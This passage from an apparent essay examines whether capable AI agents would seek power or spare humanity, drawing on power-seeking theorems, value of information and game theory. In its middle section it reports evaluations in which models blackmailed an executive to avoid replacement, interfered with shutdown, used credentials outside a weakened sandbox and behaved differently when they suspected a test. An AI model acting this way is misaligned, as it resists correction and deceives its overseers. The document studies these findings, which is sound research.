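Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) develops a mathematical version of the argument. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states. Each action moves it to another state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the agent collects a reward that depends on the state. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values future rewards. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths as much as a reward now.

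Write V\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) for the largest total reward, discounted in this way, that an agent can get starting from state *s* when its reward function is *R*. The power of a state is the average of this best attainable value over many possible reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER<sub>D</sub>(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V\*<sub>R</sub>(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over that distribution. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

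Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room it can never leave. The right door leads to a hall with three such rooms, and the agent may pick any one of them. The agent cares only about which room it ends up in, and we know nothing about its preferences, so we draw a reward for each of the four rooms independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A single draw averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so the left-hand room has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are behind the right door, so going right is optimal three times in four. With a hundred rooms off the hall, it would be optimal about 99 times in a hundred.

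The theorem relies on symmetry, so it does not need independent draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. Six of these put the 4 behind the left door, and 18 put it behind the right. If an assignment favours the left door, swapping the left room's reward with one on the right makes it favour the right door.

Turner and colleagues generalise this. They require the options after one action to contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the agent can reach those options only through these actions, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. This is a weaker result than three in four, but it holds whatever reward function the agent started with.

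Being switched off is usually a single state that leads nowhere else, like the room on the left. Turner and colleagues use the video game *Pac-Man* as an example. A ghost can end the game at once, but an agent that stays alive can still reach thousands of final situations. If the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, most ways of assigning rewards to those situations make avoiding the ghost the best choice, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring.

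They conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but did not prove, that agents who care enough about the future would gather resources to everyone else's detriment. They say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering others. The proofs cover agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that agents act perfectly and extends the result to a wide range of decision-makers that someone could direct toward different outcomes, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of those outcomes.

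### From useful to likely

Great wealth would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much of their time and probably fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to distinguish what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue, two ideas that Bostrom's thesis conflates.

Thorstad (2024) adds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that even if many agents would pursue power, they might not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone who wants to predict a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples, and a theorem about keeping options open can't show that.

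A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), uses the theorem's own reasoning to challenge it. The paper imagines that engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If AI systems really would go, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. But if any sensible system would see that these states are all much alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

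This is a strong objection to the theorem, because the number of states depends on how finely someone chooses to divide up the world. It is much weaker against Omohundro's informal argument. The chess robot would refuse Dreamland, just as it refuses to be switched off, because there is no chess in either state.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about real agents by rearranging rewards. If someone values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, one rearrangement swaps the two values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes produces many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit a crime. The person didn't get these values at random from their upbringing, and an AI system doesn't get its values at random from training. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers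 usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive to seek power.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be random, and finds that surprisingly little follows. In a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. But people gather resources for what they can do later, so a single choice with nothing after it leaves out most of what Bostrom was talking about.

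In more complicated choices, Gallow does find that agents with random desires tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve their own desires, and allow more choices later. If a game offers ten different prizes, one a day, and ends when the player takes one, a player with random tastes will pass up the first prize nine times in ten, by the same arithmetic as for the rooms behind the doors.

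But a preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's games, the player can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. A player who survives gets the same choice again. Gallow concludes that an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger, because playing can lead to many more choices.

That conclusion depends on what the desires are about. Gallow allows the agent to care about every detail of how the game goes, so surviving two rounds and surviving five are different outcomes, and the agent might want either one most. An agent that wanted to make paperclips for as long as possible would take the safe option. Staying alive is useful for goals that take time and concern the world outside the game, and people usually build machines to pursue goals of that kind.

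### How much power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend the part of the idea that is right. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it could bring about and the probabilities it could give them. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get there, unless the agent doesn't care about anything. Survival, free information and all-purpose resources such as money come fairly close to widening an agent's range in this way.

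Most real choices involve giving something up. Suppose a canteen serves one of four dishes at random. A veto card lets a customer strike off one dish, leaving the other three equally likely. A favourite card raises the chance of one dish to a half and lowers each of the others to a sixth. The table shows each customer's chance of getting a dish they like.

| Customer | With the veto card | With the favourite card |
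|---|---|---|
| Likes every dish but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one dish | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. So neither card gives more power in a sense that would let us predict a stranger's choice. Tarsney uses a case with this structure to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

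The problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position could be better for it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore of little use for predicting the behavior of an agent among rivals of similar strength, for which seeking power is dangerous and rules out such things as a quiet life. It is much more useful when an agent has a good chance of taking control.

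This result is a problem for the proportion claim. If greater capability brings near-absolute power within reach, the temptation to take it also grows, unless the agent already expects to do well without it or its goals rule it out. The result partly supports Smart's reliance on networks, because seizing power is difficult among evenly matched agents, but it stops being difficult for an agent that outgrows the rest.

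One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney describes friends who are ordering a pizza and are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

An agent with lasting goals in the outside world and no strong scruples will usually have a reason to avoid being switched off and to take power when it can do so with little effort or risk. Whether an actual AI system is such an agent depends on its training.

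### What AI models have done under threat

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that it understood the moral problem, but people often do things even when they can explain why they are wrong, and models may too.

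Researchers at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and elsewhere tested what 16 models from several companies did when they could act inside fictional firms and had access to the firms' email (Lynch et al., *Agentic Misalignment*, 2025). In the best-known scenario, the model had a goal such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead.

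The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself or its goal, so these percentages do not estimate how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers knew of no real case of such blackmail. The study does show that a model can identify the right answer and still act against it.

The researchers also varied the model's motive. When nobody threatened to replace it and the firm's plans did not conflict with its goal, the blackmail almost disappeared, as Omohundro and Bostrom would predict. But many models still resorted to blackmail when they read in the emails that the replacement would pursue the same goal. A purely instrumental agent should have welcomed a better successor. The models may have placed some value on their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back.

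In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit, studied a simpler situation. They gave models a series of basic maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

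Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they told the model clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, and it stopped resisting. This makes a hidden wish to survive an unlikely explanation. It doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no wish to survive either and resists shutdown only so that it can finish its games. But the robot, unlike the model, would have kept resisting after a clear instruction to allow the shutdown.

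### Whether training or capability explains the improvement

Newer models do much better on some of these tests, and Anthropic's more recent ones have almost stopped using blackmail in the scenario with the executive. In November 2026, Anthropic released results from a different test, of unauthorised access. The company ran models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and counted the scenarios in which a model used files or login credentials from outside. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

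Mythos 5 was far more capable than any model of 2025 but still went outside the sandbox in well over a third of scenarios, which would be hard to explain if capability produced restraint by itself. Supporters of the proportion claim might point out that Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5 and broke the rules less than a tenth as often. The difference between 3.3 and 3.1 per cent is too small to show which of the two newer models is better behaved.

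Training is a more likely explanation. Developers who see a figure like 39 per cent have good reason to try to lower it before the next release. Changing only the training of models of roughly fixed ability would separate the two explanations, and Anthropic did something close to this with older Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. So training can produce a fall as large as the one in the sandbox without a great increase in capability. A single test can mislead, however. In the same experiments, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

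Capability may still have helped. A more capable model can probably learn a general principle from training where a weaker one would learn only a few examples. If so, capability makes it easier for developers to teach a model whatever behaviour they choose, good or bad.

Greater capability also makes it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it thought it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 says that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models do. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

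A model that had learned restraint and one that was restrained only when it suspected a test could get the same score. For example, a model that broke the rules in 3 per cent of scenarios might suspect a test in 96 per cent and break the rules only in the other 4 per cent. It would then be breaking them in three of every four scenarios it took to be real. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, and its two figures can't be combined in this way because they come from different tests. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, but accepts that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

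## Whether a capable agent would preserve what it can learn from

Bostrom expects very different agents to share certain goals, and of these, knowing more is the most likely to protect something besides the agent. A rainforest contains chemistry that nobody has studied, and a city is full of facts about how people live together, so an agent that destroyed either would lose a chance to learn. If every agent, whatever it ultimately wanted, had a strong enough reason to avoid that loss, even machines that cared nothing for forests or people might spare them. The content claim would then no longer depend on information being valuable in itself.

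### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that, on average, looking at free evidence before making a decision never makes it worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Another is in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note that the philosopher Frank Ramsey left unpublished when he died in 1930.

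Suppose an agent must pick one action *a* from a list. It doesn't know which state *s* the world is in, but it gives each state a probability p(*s*), and u(*a*, *s*) measures how much it would like the result of doing *a* in *s*. If it chooses now, the best it can expect is

V<sub>now</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> p(*s*) u(*a*, *s*)

If it first makes an observation, it can pick a different action for each possible result *e*. Write p(*s*|*e*) for the probability of *s* once the agent has seen *e*. The best it can expect is then

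V<sub>after</sub> = Σ<sub>e</sub> p(*e*) max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> p(*s*|*e*) u(*a*, *s*)

Good's theorem is that V<sub>after</sub> is never less than V<sub>now</sub>. Let *a*₀ be the best action now. The agent can still choose *a*₀ after any observation, so the best action then is at least as good as *a*₀ by the agent's new estimates. V<sub>after</sub> is therefore at least Σ<sub>e</sub> p(*e*) Σ<sub>s</sub> p(*s*|*e*) u(*a*₀, *s*). For each state *s*, p(*e*) p(*s*|*e*) adds up to p(*s*) over all results *e*, so this sum equals V<sub>now</sub>.

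The agent can always ignore what it has seen. It gains on average if at least one possible result would make it prefer another action to *a*₀.

The proof puts no restriction on u, so it applies to a poisoner as much as to a doctor, and both have a reason to read a toxicology textbook. But the gain is often zero. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips gains nothing from an archive of love letters unless something in the letters could change how it makes them.

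The theorem also assumes that gathering the evidence takes no time or money, and that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities by the standard rule. Gathering the evidence must not change the events that the agent's success depends on. For example, a hostage who sees a kidnapper's face learns something, but the kidnapper then has a reason not to release the hostage.

The theorem also requires the agent to have definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under several plausible rules for choosing, it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs. For example, a cautious agent might judge every bet by the worst probability it can't rule out. It will bet on a fair coin at good odds. But if it is first told whether the coin landed the same way up as a second coin, which may be biased to any degree, it no longer has a definite probability for how the fair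 coin landed. It then turns down the good bet, so it would have done better without the information.

Good considered a single agent, but an agent with rivals may have a reason to destroy a source of information so that they can't learn from it. After the Second World War, Britain broke up most of its Colossus machines, which had helped read German ciphers, and the engineer Tommy Flowers burned the plans on orders.

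Within these limits, any agent has a reason to look at relevant evidence. That alone doesn't give it a reason to preserve the source, because an agent that can look at a forest now doesn't need the forest later.

### Choices that cannot be undone

An agent has a reason to preserve a source of information when it can't learn everything from it at once. Suppose an agent would gain 10 by destroying a forest now, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the forest holds information worth 150 to it, such as the recipe for a chemical it needs. If the agent can't learn more before deciding, keeping the forest is worth 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, which is less than 10, so it destroys the forest.

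Now suppose the agent can wait a year, learn whether the information is there, and still convert the land for 9 if it isn't. Waiting is worth 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 9 = 16.05, so it waits. The forest survives the year and has a 5% chance of surviving after that.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes the general argument by considering whether to develop a wilderness when nobody could reverse the development and people would learn more about its consequences over time. Someone who expects to learn should value preservation more than someone who ignores that prospect. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the forest example, an agent that ignored the prospect of learning would value waiting at only 9, since it would expect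 to clear the land next year anyway. The prospect of learning therefore adds 7.05.

An agent that could easily regrow the forest would not need to wait. The argument also depends on how the agent learns. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But a mining company often has to drill into a hill to find out what is in it, so wanting to learn is a reason to start digging.

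Arrow and Fisher's conclusion can also change if the agent can destroy part of the forest and keep the rest. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some results for all-or-nothing choices need modification when the developer can choose how much to develop. By a common rule of thumb in ecology, the number of species in an area grows with roughly the fourth root of its size, so a tenth of the forest would hold more than half of its species. An agent that wanted only the information might keep just that tenth. Similarly, a few thousand people would carry most of humanity's common genetic variation.

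Quasi-option value doesn't always favor preservation either. If a rival will take the land next year, leaving the forest alone is also irreversible, because the agent loses its chance to clear it. An agent that keeps its options open will also try to keep the option of destroying the forest.

### What to keep when there isn't room for everything

In the 1990s the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how someone with a limited budget should choose which species to protect. He compared each species to a library and measured the diversity of a group of libraries by how many different books they held. Suppose two large libraries have 100 books each but share 95 of them, while a small one has 30 books that neither of the others has. A fire in the small library would destroy the last copies of 30 books, compared with 5 for a fire in either large one.

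Weitzman's rule is to give priority to the projects with the highest score on

(D + U) × ΔP / C

D is the species' distinctiveness (roughly, the books that would be lost with it), and U is the value people place on the species for other reasons. ΔP is how much the project would improve the species' chance of survival, and C is the project's cost.

If somebody photographs every page in the small library, D falls to zero and only U remains. U is also zero for an agent that keeps species only to learn from them.

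### Scanning the forest and then destroying it

The forest loses its protection in the same way. Suppose a scan costs 1 and captures all the information. An agent that scans the forest and then destroys it can expect 16.5, which is 10 for the land plus 7.5 for the information, minus 1 for the scan.

| What the agent does | Expected value | What happens to the forest |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it and learns nothing | 7.5 | It survives |
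| Destroys it now | 10 | It is gone |
| Waits, learns, then decides | 16.05 | It survives one time in twenty |
| Scans it, then destroys it | 16.5 | It is gone, but the information survives |

The agent's best choice is to scan the forest and then destroy it, which protects the information but not the forest itself. When the agent could learn only by waiting, it had to choose between the land and whatever information the forest held, but scanning gives it both.

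Small changes would reverse this result. If the scan cost more than 1.45, or missed more than 6 per cent of the information's value, the agent would do better to wait. But scans tend to get cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about 100 million dollars in 2001 and costs less than a thousand now. Cheaper scans are a problem for the proportion claim, because an agent that is better at copying things has less reason to keep the originals. A more capable agent might also think of more questions to ask about a living forest, which would be a reason to keep it, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

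### Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has proposed building an AI that seeks knowledge for its own sake. He argued that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He thought this safer than programming in a morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's "pro-humanity" argument in a critique of the plan, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

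Musk gave a fuller version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He added that destroying humanity would let it build only slightly more robots, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity".

Musk made the argument again in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) translated it as *Musk's Latest Interview*. Musk said that a curious system would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a humanity living on many planets would be far more worth studying than a dead universe. Isaacson asked whether being rich in information was therefore a survival strategy for humans, and Musk agreed that one could conclude that.

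A curious machine could value the love letters even if they weren't useful, which removes one limit of Good's theorem. But somebody has to make the machine curious, so the argument no longer applies to every intelligent agent. Curiosity also doesn't solve the problem of the scan, since a machine that is curious about people could be satisfied with a copy of them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, destroy the originals as an inconvenience, and run simulations until it lost interest.

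In December 2026 Musk gave *Tablet* magazine's podcast another reason to keep people. In Huxiu's translation, he says nobody knows how robust digital intelligence will be, whereas humans are resilient, so they should remain as its backstop. This argument protects bearers, because a record of humanity can't restart a failed computer. But it wouldn't protect many of them, and it would apply only until the machine built a better backup. In the same interview, Musk suggests storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, a sensible precaution that would also reduce what a curious machine would lose if we died.

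### What curiosity does to its subjects

Alexander replies to Musk that scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually harm them. A curious machine might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable to compare it with the other half. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because an experiment that hurts its subjects still counts as free if the agent doesn't mind hurting them.

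Patel reminded Musk that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and have not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk replied that people have created reserves for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. But wild chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. American laboratories also infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV, because an animal so similar to us could teach us so much. The US National Institutes of Health decided in 2015 to end its support for such research, partly because researchers had other ways to learn. An expert panel had found most of the research unnecessary, and people had become more concerned about the animals.

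Even an observer that only watches can do terrible harm. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to see what the disease would do to them. Its doctors kept withholding treatment after penicillin had become the standard cure, because treating the men would have ended the study. Musk expects a superintelligence to watch our wars and take notes, as we do when groups of chimpanzees fight. A machine studying how humanity develops would have the same reason not to help us.

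### Three kinds of curiosity

Alexander also doubts that anyone could give a machine the right kind of curiosity. Developers can reward an AI for behaving curiously, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Alexander imagines an AI that explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune, which it might do for any of several reasons.

A capable agent might want to be certain about everything. An empty solar system is much easier to be certain about than one with people in it, so the agent would have a reason to empty it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk had said that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, and Mowshowitz replies that this question is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

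A capable agent might instead want to be surprised, and random noise would then suit it better than people. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained software agents that earned a reward whenever they failed to predict what they would see next. When the researchers added a television to a maze and let the agents change the channel, the agents took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed rewarding a machine when its predictions improve. Such a machine would soon ignore the television, because it can't get better at predicting noise. It would keep studying a forest or a civilisation as long as its predictions kept improving. This is probably the closest of the three to what Musk has in mind, but it gives the machine no reason to preserve anything it has finished learning from.

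### When the lessons run out

Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen. Alexander points out that once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown.

The forest example can show how much an agent's decision to preserve a source depends on whether the source keeps producing something new. Suppose that the land is worth 10 whenever the agent clears it, and that a gain next year counts for 95 per cent as much as the same gain now. By waiting another year to clear the forest, the agent gives up 0.5. If the forest produces new information worth 1 every year, the agent will keep it for ever. If the information is worth 1 in the first year and loses a tenth of its value each year, the agent will keep the forest for seven years and then clear it, because the eighth year's information would be worth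 only 0.48.

The best reply on behalf of living things is that they keep producing new information. Species evolve, and people invent things that no earlier record contains. A perfect scan of England in 1580 would have included the teenage Shakespeare but none of his plays. A machine could run a simulation forward from the scan, but accurately simulating a person might take far more energy than the person uses, so the machine might do better to leave the person alone and watch.

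This reply works only if the machine wants an accurate simulation. If it wants to know how intelligent beings behave in general, a crude one may be enough, and Alexander suggests that the simulated people might be as simple as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*. A simulation detailed enough to replace us might also contain people who can suffer. They would hold the information in our place, but that would not make the machine any kinder to them.

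Keeping humans would also have to be more interesting than anything else the machine could do with the same resources. Musk compares Earth with Mars, but being more interesting than rocks doesn't show that humans meet this condition. When Patel asked why an AI wouldn't prefer the new things it could turn us into, Musk answered that extra robots would be identical to one another. Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't make them different. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same kind of objection to a machine that values truth above all else, since happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

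### What a scan leaves out

Another good reply is that nobody knows in advance what a scan should record. Victorian collectors kept birds' eggs mainly for their beauty and rarity, and a museum could have saved space by photographing the eggs and throwing them away. In 1967 the biologist Derek Ratcliffe weighed and measured peregrine eggshells from collections and found that they had become much thinner since the late 1940s, which helped show how the pesticide DDT was harming birds of prey. Photographs would not have recorded shell thickness, because nobody had thought to ask about it.

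An agent that understood this would be reluctant to discard originals, especially if it expected to become much more intelligent and ask better questions. But this reluctance might do little for living things. The egg collectors preserved the shells by making a small hole in each one and blowing out the contents. Similarly, a machine preparing for any future question could keep frozen samples of every species, including humans, without keeping any of them alive.

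The case for leaving the originals alive is much stronger if the machine gives up almost nothing by doing so. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that had spread through the solar system could leave us our planet and our sunlight and lose very little. Even a slight interest in what we might do next could then be enough reason to spare us. A machine that had not yet left Earth would give up nearly everything within its reach by sparing the planet. People would meet this machine first, and Musk's argument that destroying us would gain it only a few more robots does not apply to it.

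## Whether cooperation extends to those who have little power

A machine that had learned all it wanted from people might still keep them alive because they were useful partners. Most theories of convergent ethics rely on a similar argument, that agents who help one another do better than agents who cheat, so decent behaviour spreads. Smart's account of networks whose members police one another depends on it, and so does Goertzel's hope that compassion will last. The argument works well for agents who can reward and punish each other, but the scope claim also covers agents who can't.

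### Why cooperation can pay

Game theorists usually study the question with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Two selfish players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

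Meeting again changes this. Let the discount factor δ be what a point in the next round is worth now, which is less than a full point if the player is impatient or the game might end. Suppose each player threatens to defect for ever after a single betrayal. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

while one who betrays the other now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

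5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. A player who cares about the next round at least half as much as this one has a selfish reason to cooperate.

The result shows that cooperation can last once it starts, but it doesn't show that cooperation will start. Constant defection by both players can also last, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Cooperation also requires that the players not know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, both will defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, the threat of doing so can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that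 with a known number of rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against one another. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a larger tournament, and Tit for Tat won again. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won on total points because it kept up long runs of cooperation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that later champions were also largely cooperative.

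In *Nonzero* (2000), the journalist Robert Wright built a theory of history on this logic. He argues that biological and cultural evolution keep producing situations in which both sides can gain. Writing, money and roads let people deal with increasingly distant strangers, and people who depend on strangers have a reason to treat them decently. Wright has said that one of many reasons not to bomb the Japanese is that they built his minivan. That is a real reason, but it would disappear if he could build minivans more cheaply himself.

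### Extortion

Cooperation that pays can also be very unfair. In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found strategies for the repeated game with which, in a phrase that *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes, a player can enforce "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards". One of their examples looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

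| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, whatever the victim does, the extortioner's gain above 1 point a round is three times the victim's. A victim who refuses to cooperate gets 1 a round. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) explains that the victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. With these numbers, that earns the victim about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73, compared with the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

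Extortioners do badly against each other because each one's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies therefore evolve into less coercive ones. This is reassuring for a single population whose members all meet.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then never have to face each other. Machines and people would be separate populations. The advantage goes to whichever side adapts more slowly, because the other side adjusts to its terms. People may adapt more slowly than machines, but a machine could still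 gain the advantage by deciding never to change its terms.

People do give in to such treatment. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which human subjects played against computer programs. When the games were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

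An extortioner at least wants its victim to stay in the game.

### When one side can end the game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the worst a player can do is defect, and the other player can retaliate in the next round. A much stronger party may be able to take everything at once, leaving no next round. Suppose the stronger party gains 10 per period by trading with a weaker party, or 300 once by seizing what the weaker party owns. Trade is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.95, trade is worth 200, so seizure is worth more. At 0.98, trade is worth 500, which is more than seizure. The two are equal at about 0.967.

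Whether growing capability makes seizure more attractive depends on how it changes each of these numbers.

The gain from trade may rise for a while, since a more capable agent has bigger projects and can use more help. Economists would add that trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything, as a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one. But that argument compares trading only with doing without the secretary, not with taking the secretary's property. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". Soares uses horses as an example. They could still pull carts, but tractors and lorries did the work for less, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by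 1960.

The gain from seizure probably rises, because better technology gets more out of the same land and metal, and better weapons make them easier to take. The weaker party can reduce that gain if it can hide, fight or destroy what it owns. If people could spoil half of the 300 before losing it, trade would be the better choice even at 0.95, so the weaker party can be worth trading with even if it would lose a fight.

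The discount factor probably rises too, because an agent that expects to survive for a very long time has reason to care about distant periods. This looks like the most promising argument for the convergence theories. However, patience favours trade over seizure only if seizure brings a one-time gain. Land and sunlight keep yielding, so an agent that takes them also gains more the longer it looks ahead.

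| What the stronger party does | Worth at δ = 0.95 | Worth at δ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades for 10 a period | 200 | 500 |
| Trades for 5 a period | 100 | 250 |
| Seizes 300 once | 300 | 300 |
| Seizes something that yields 15 a period | 300 | 750 |

If the seized property yields more each period than trade does, no amount of patience will protect the weaker party. This is a problem for the claim that these ethics develop in proportion to complexity, because as the strong become more capable, two of the three numbers eventually change in ways that hurt the weak, and the third helps them only in some cases.

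### Stronger powers that may be watching

In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos and demanded that it submit. According to the historian Thucydides, the Melians replied that Athens should uphold mercy as a general rule, because it might need mercy itself one day. The Athenians said they would take that risk. They killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children. Twelve years later Sparta defeated Athens, and some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused.

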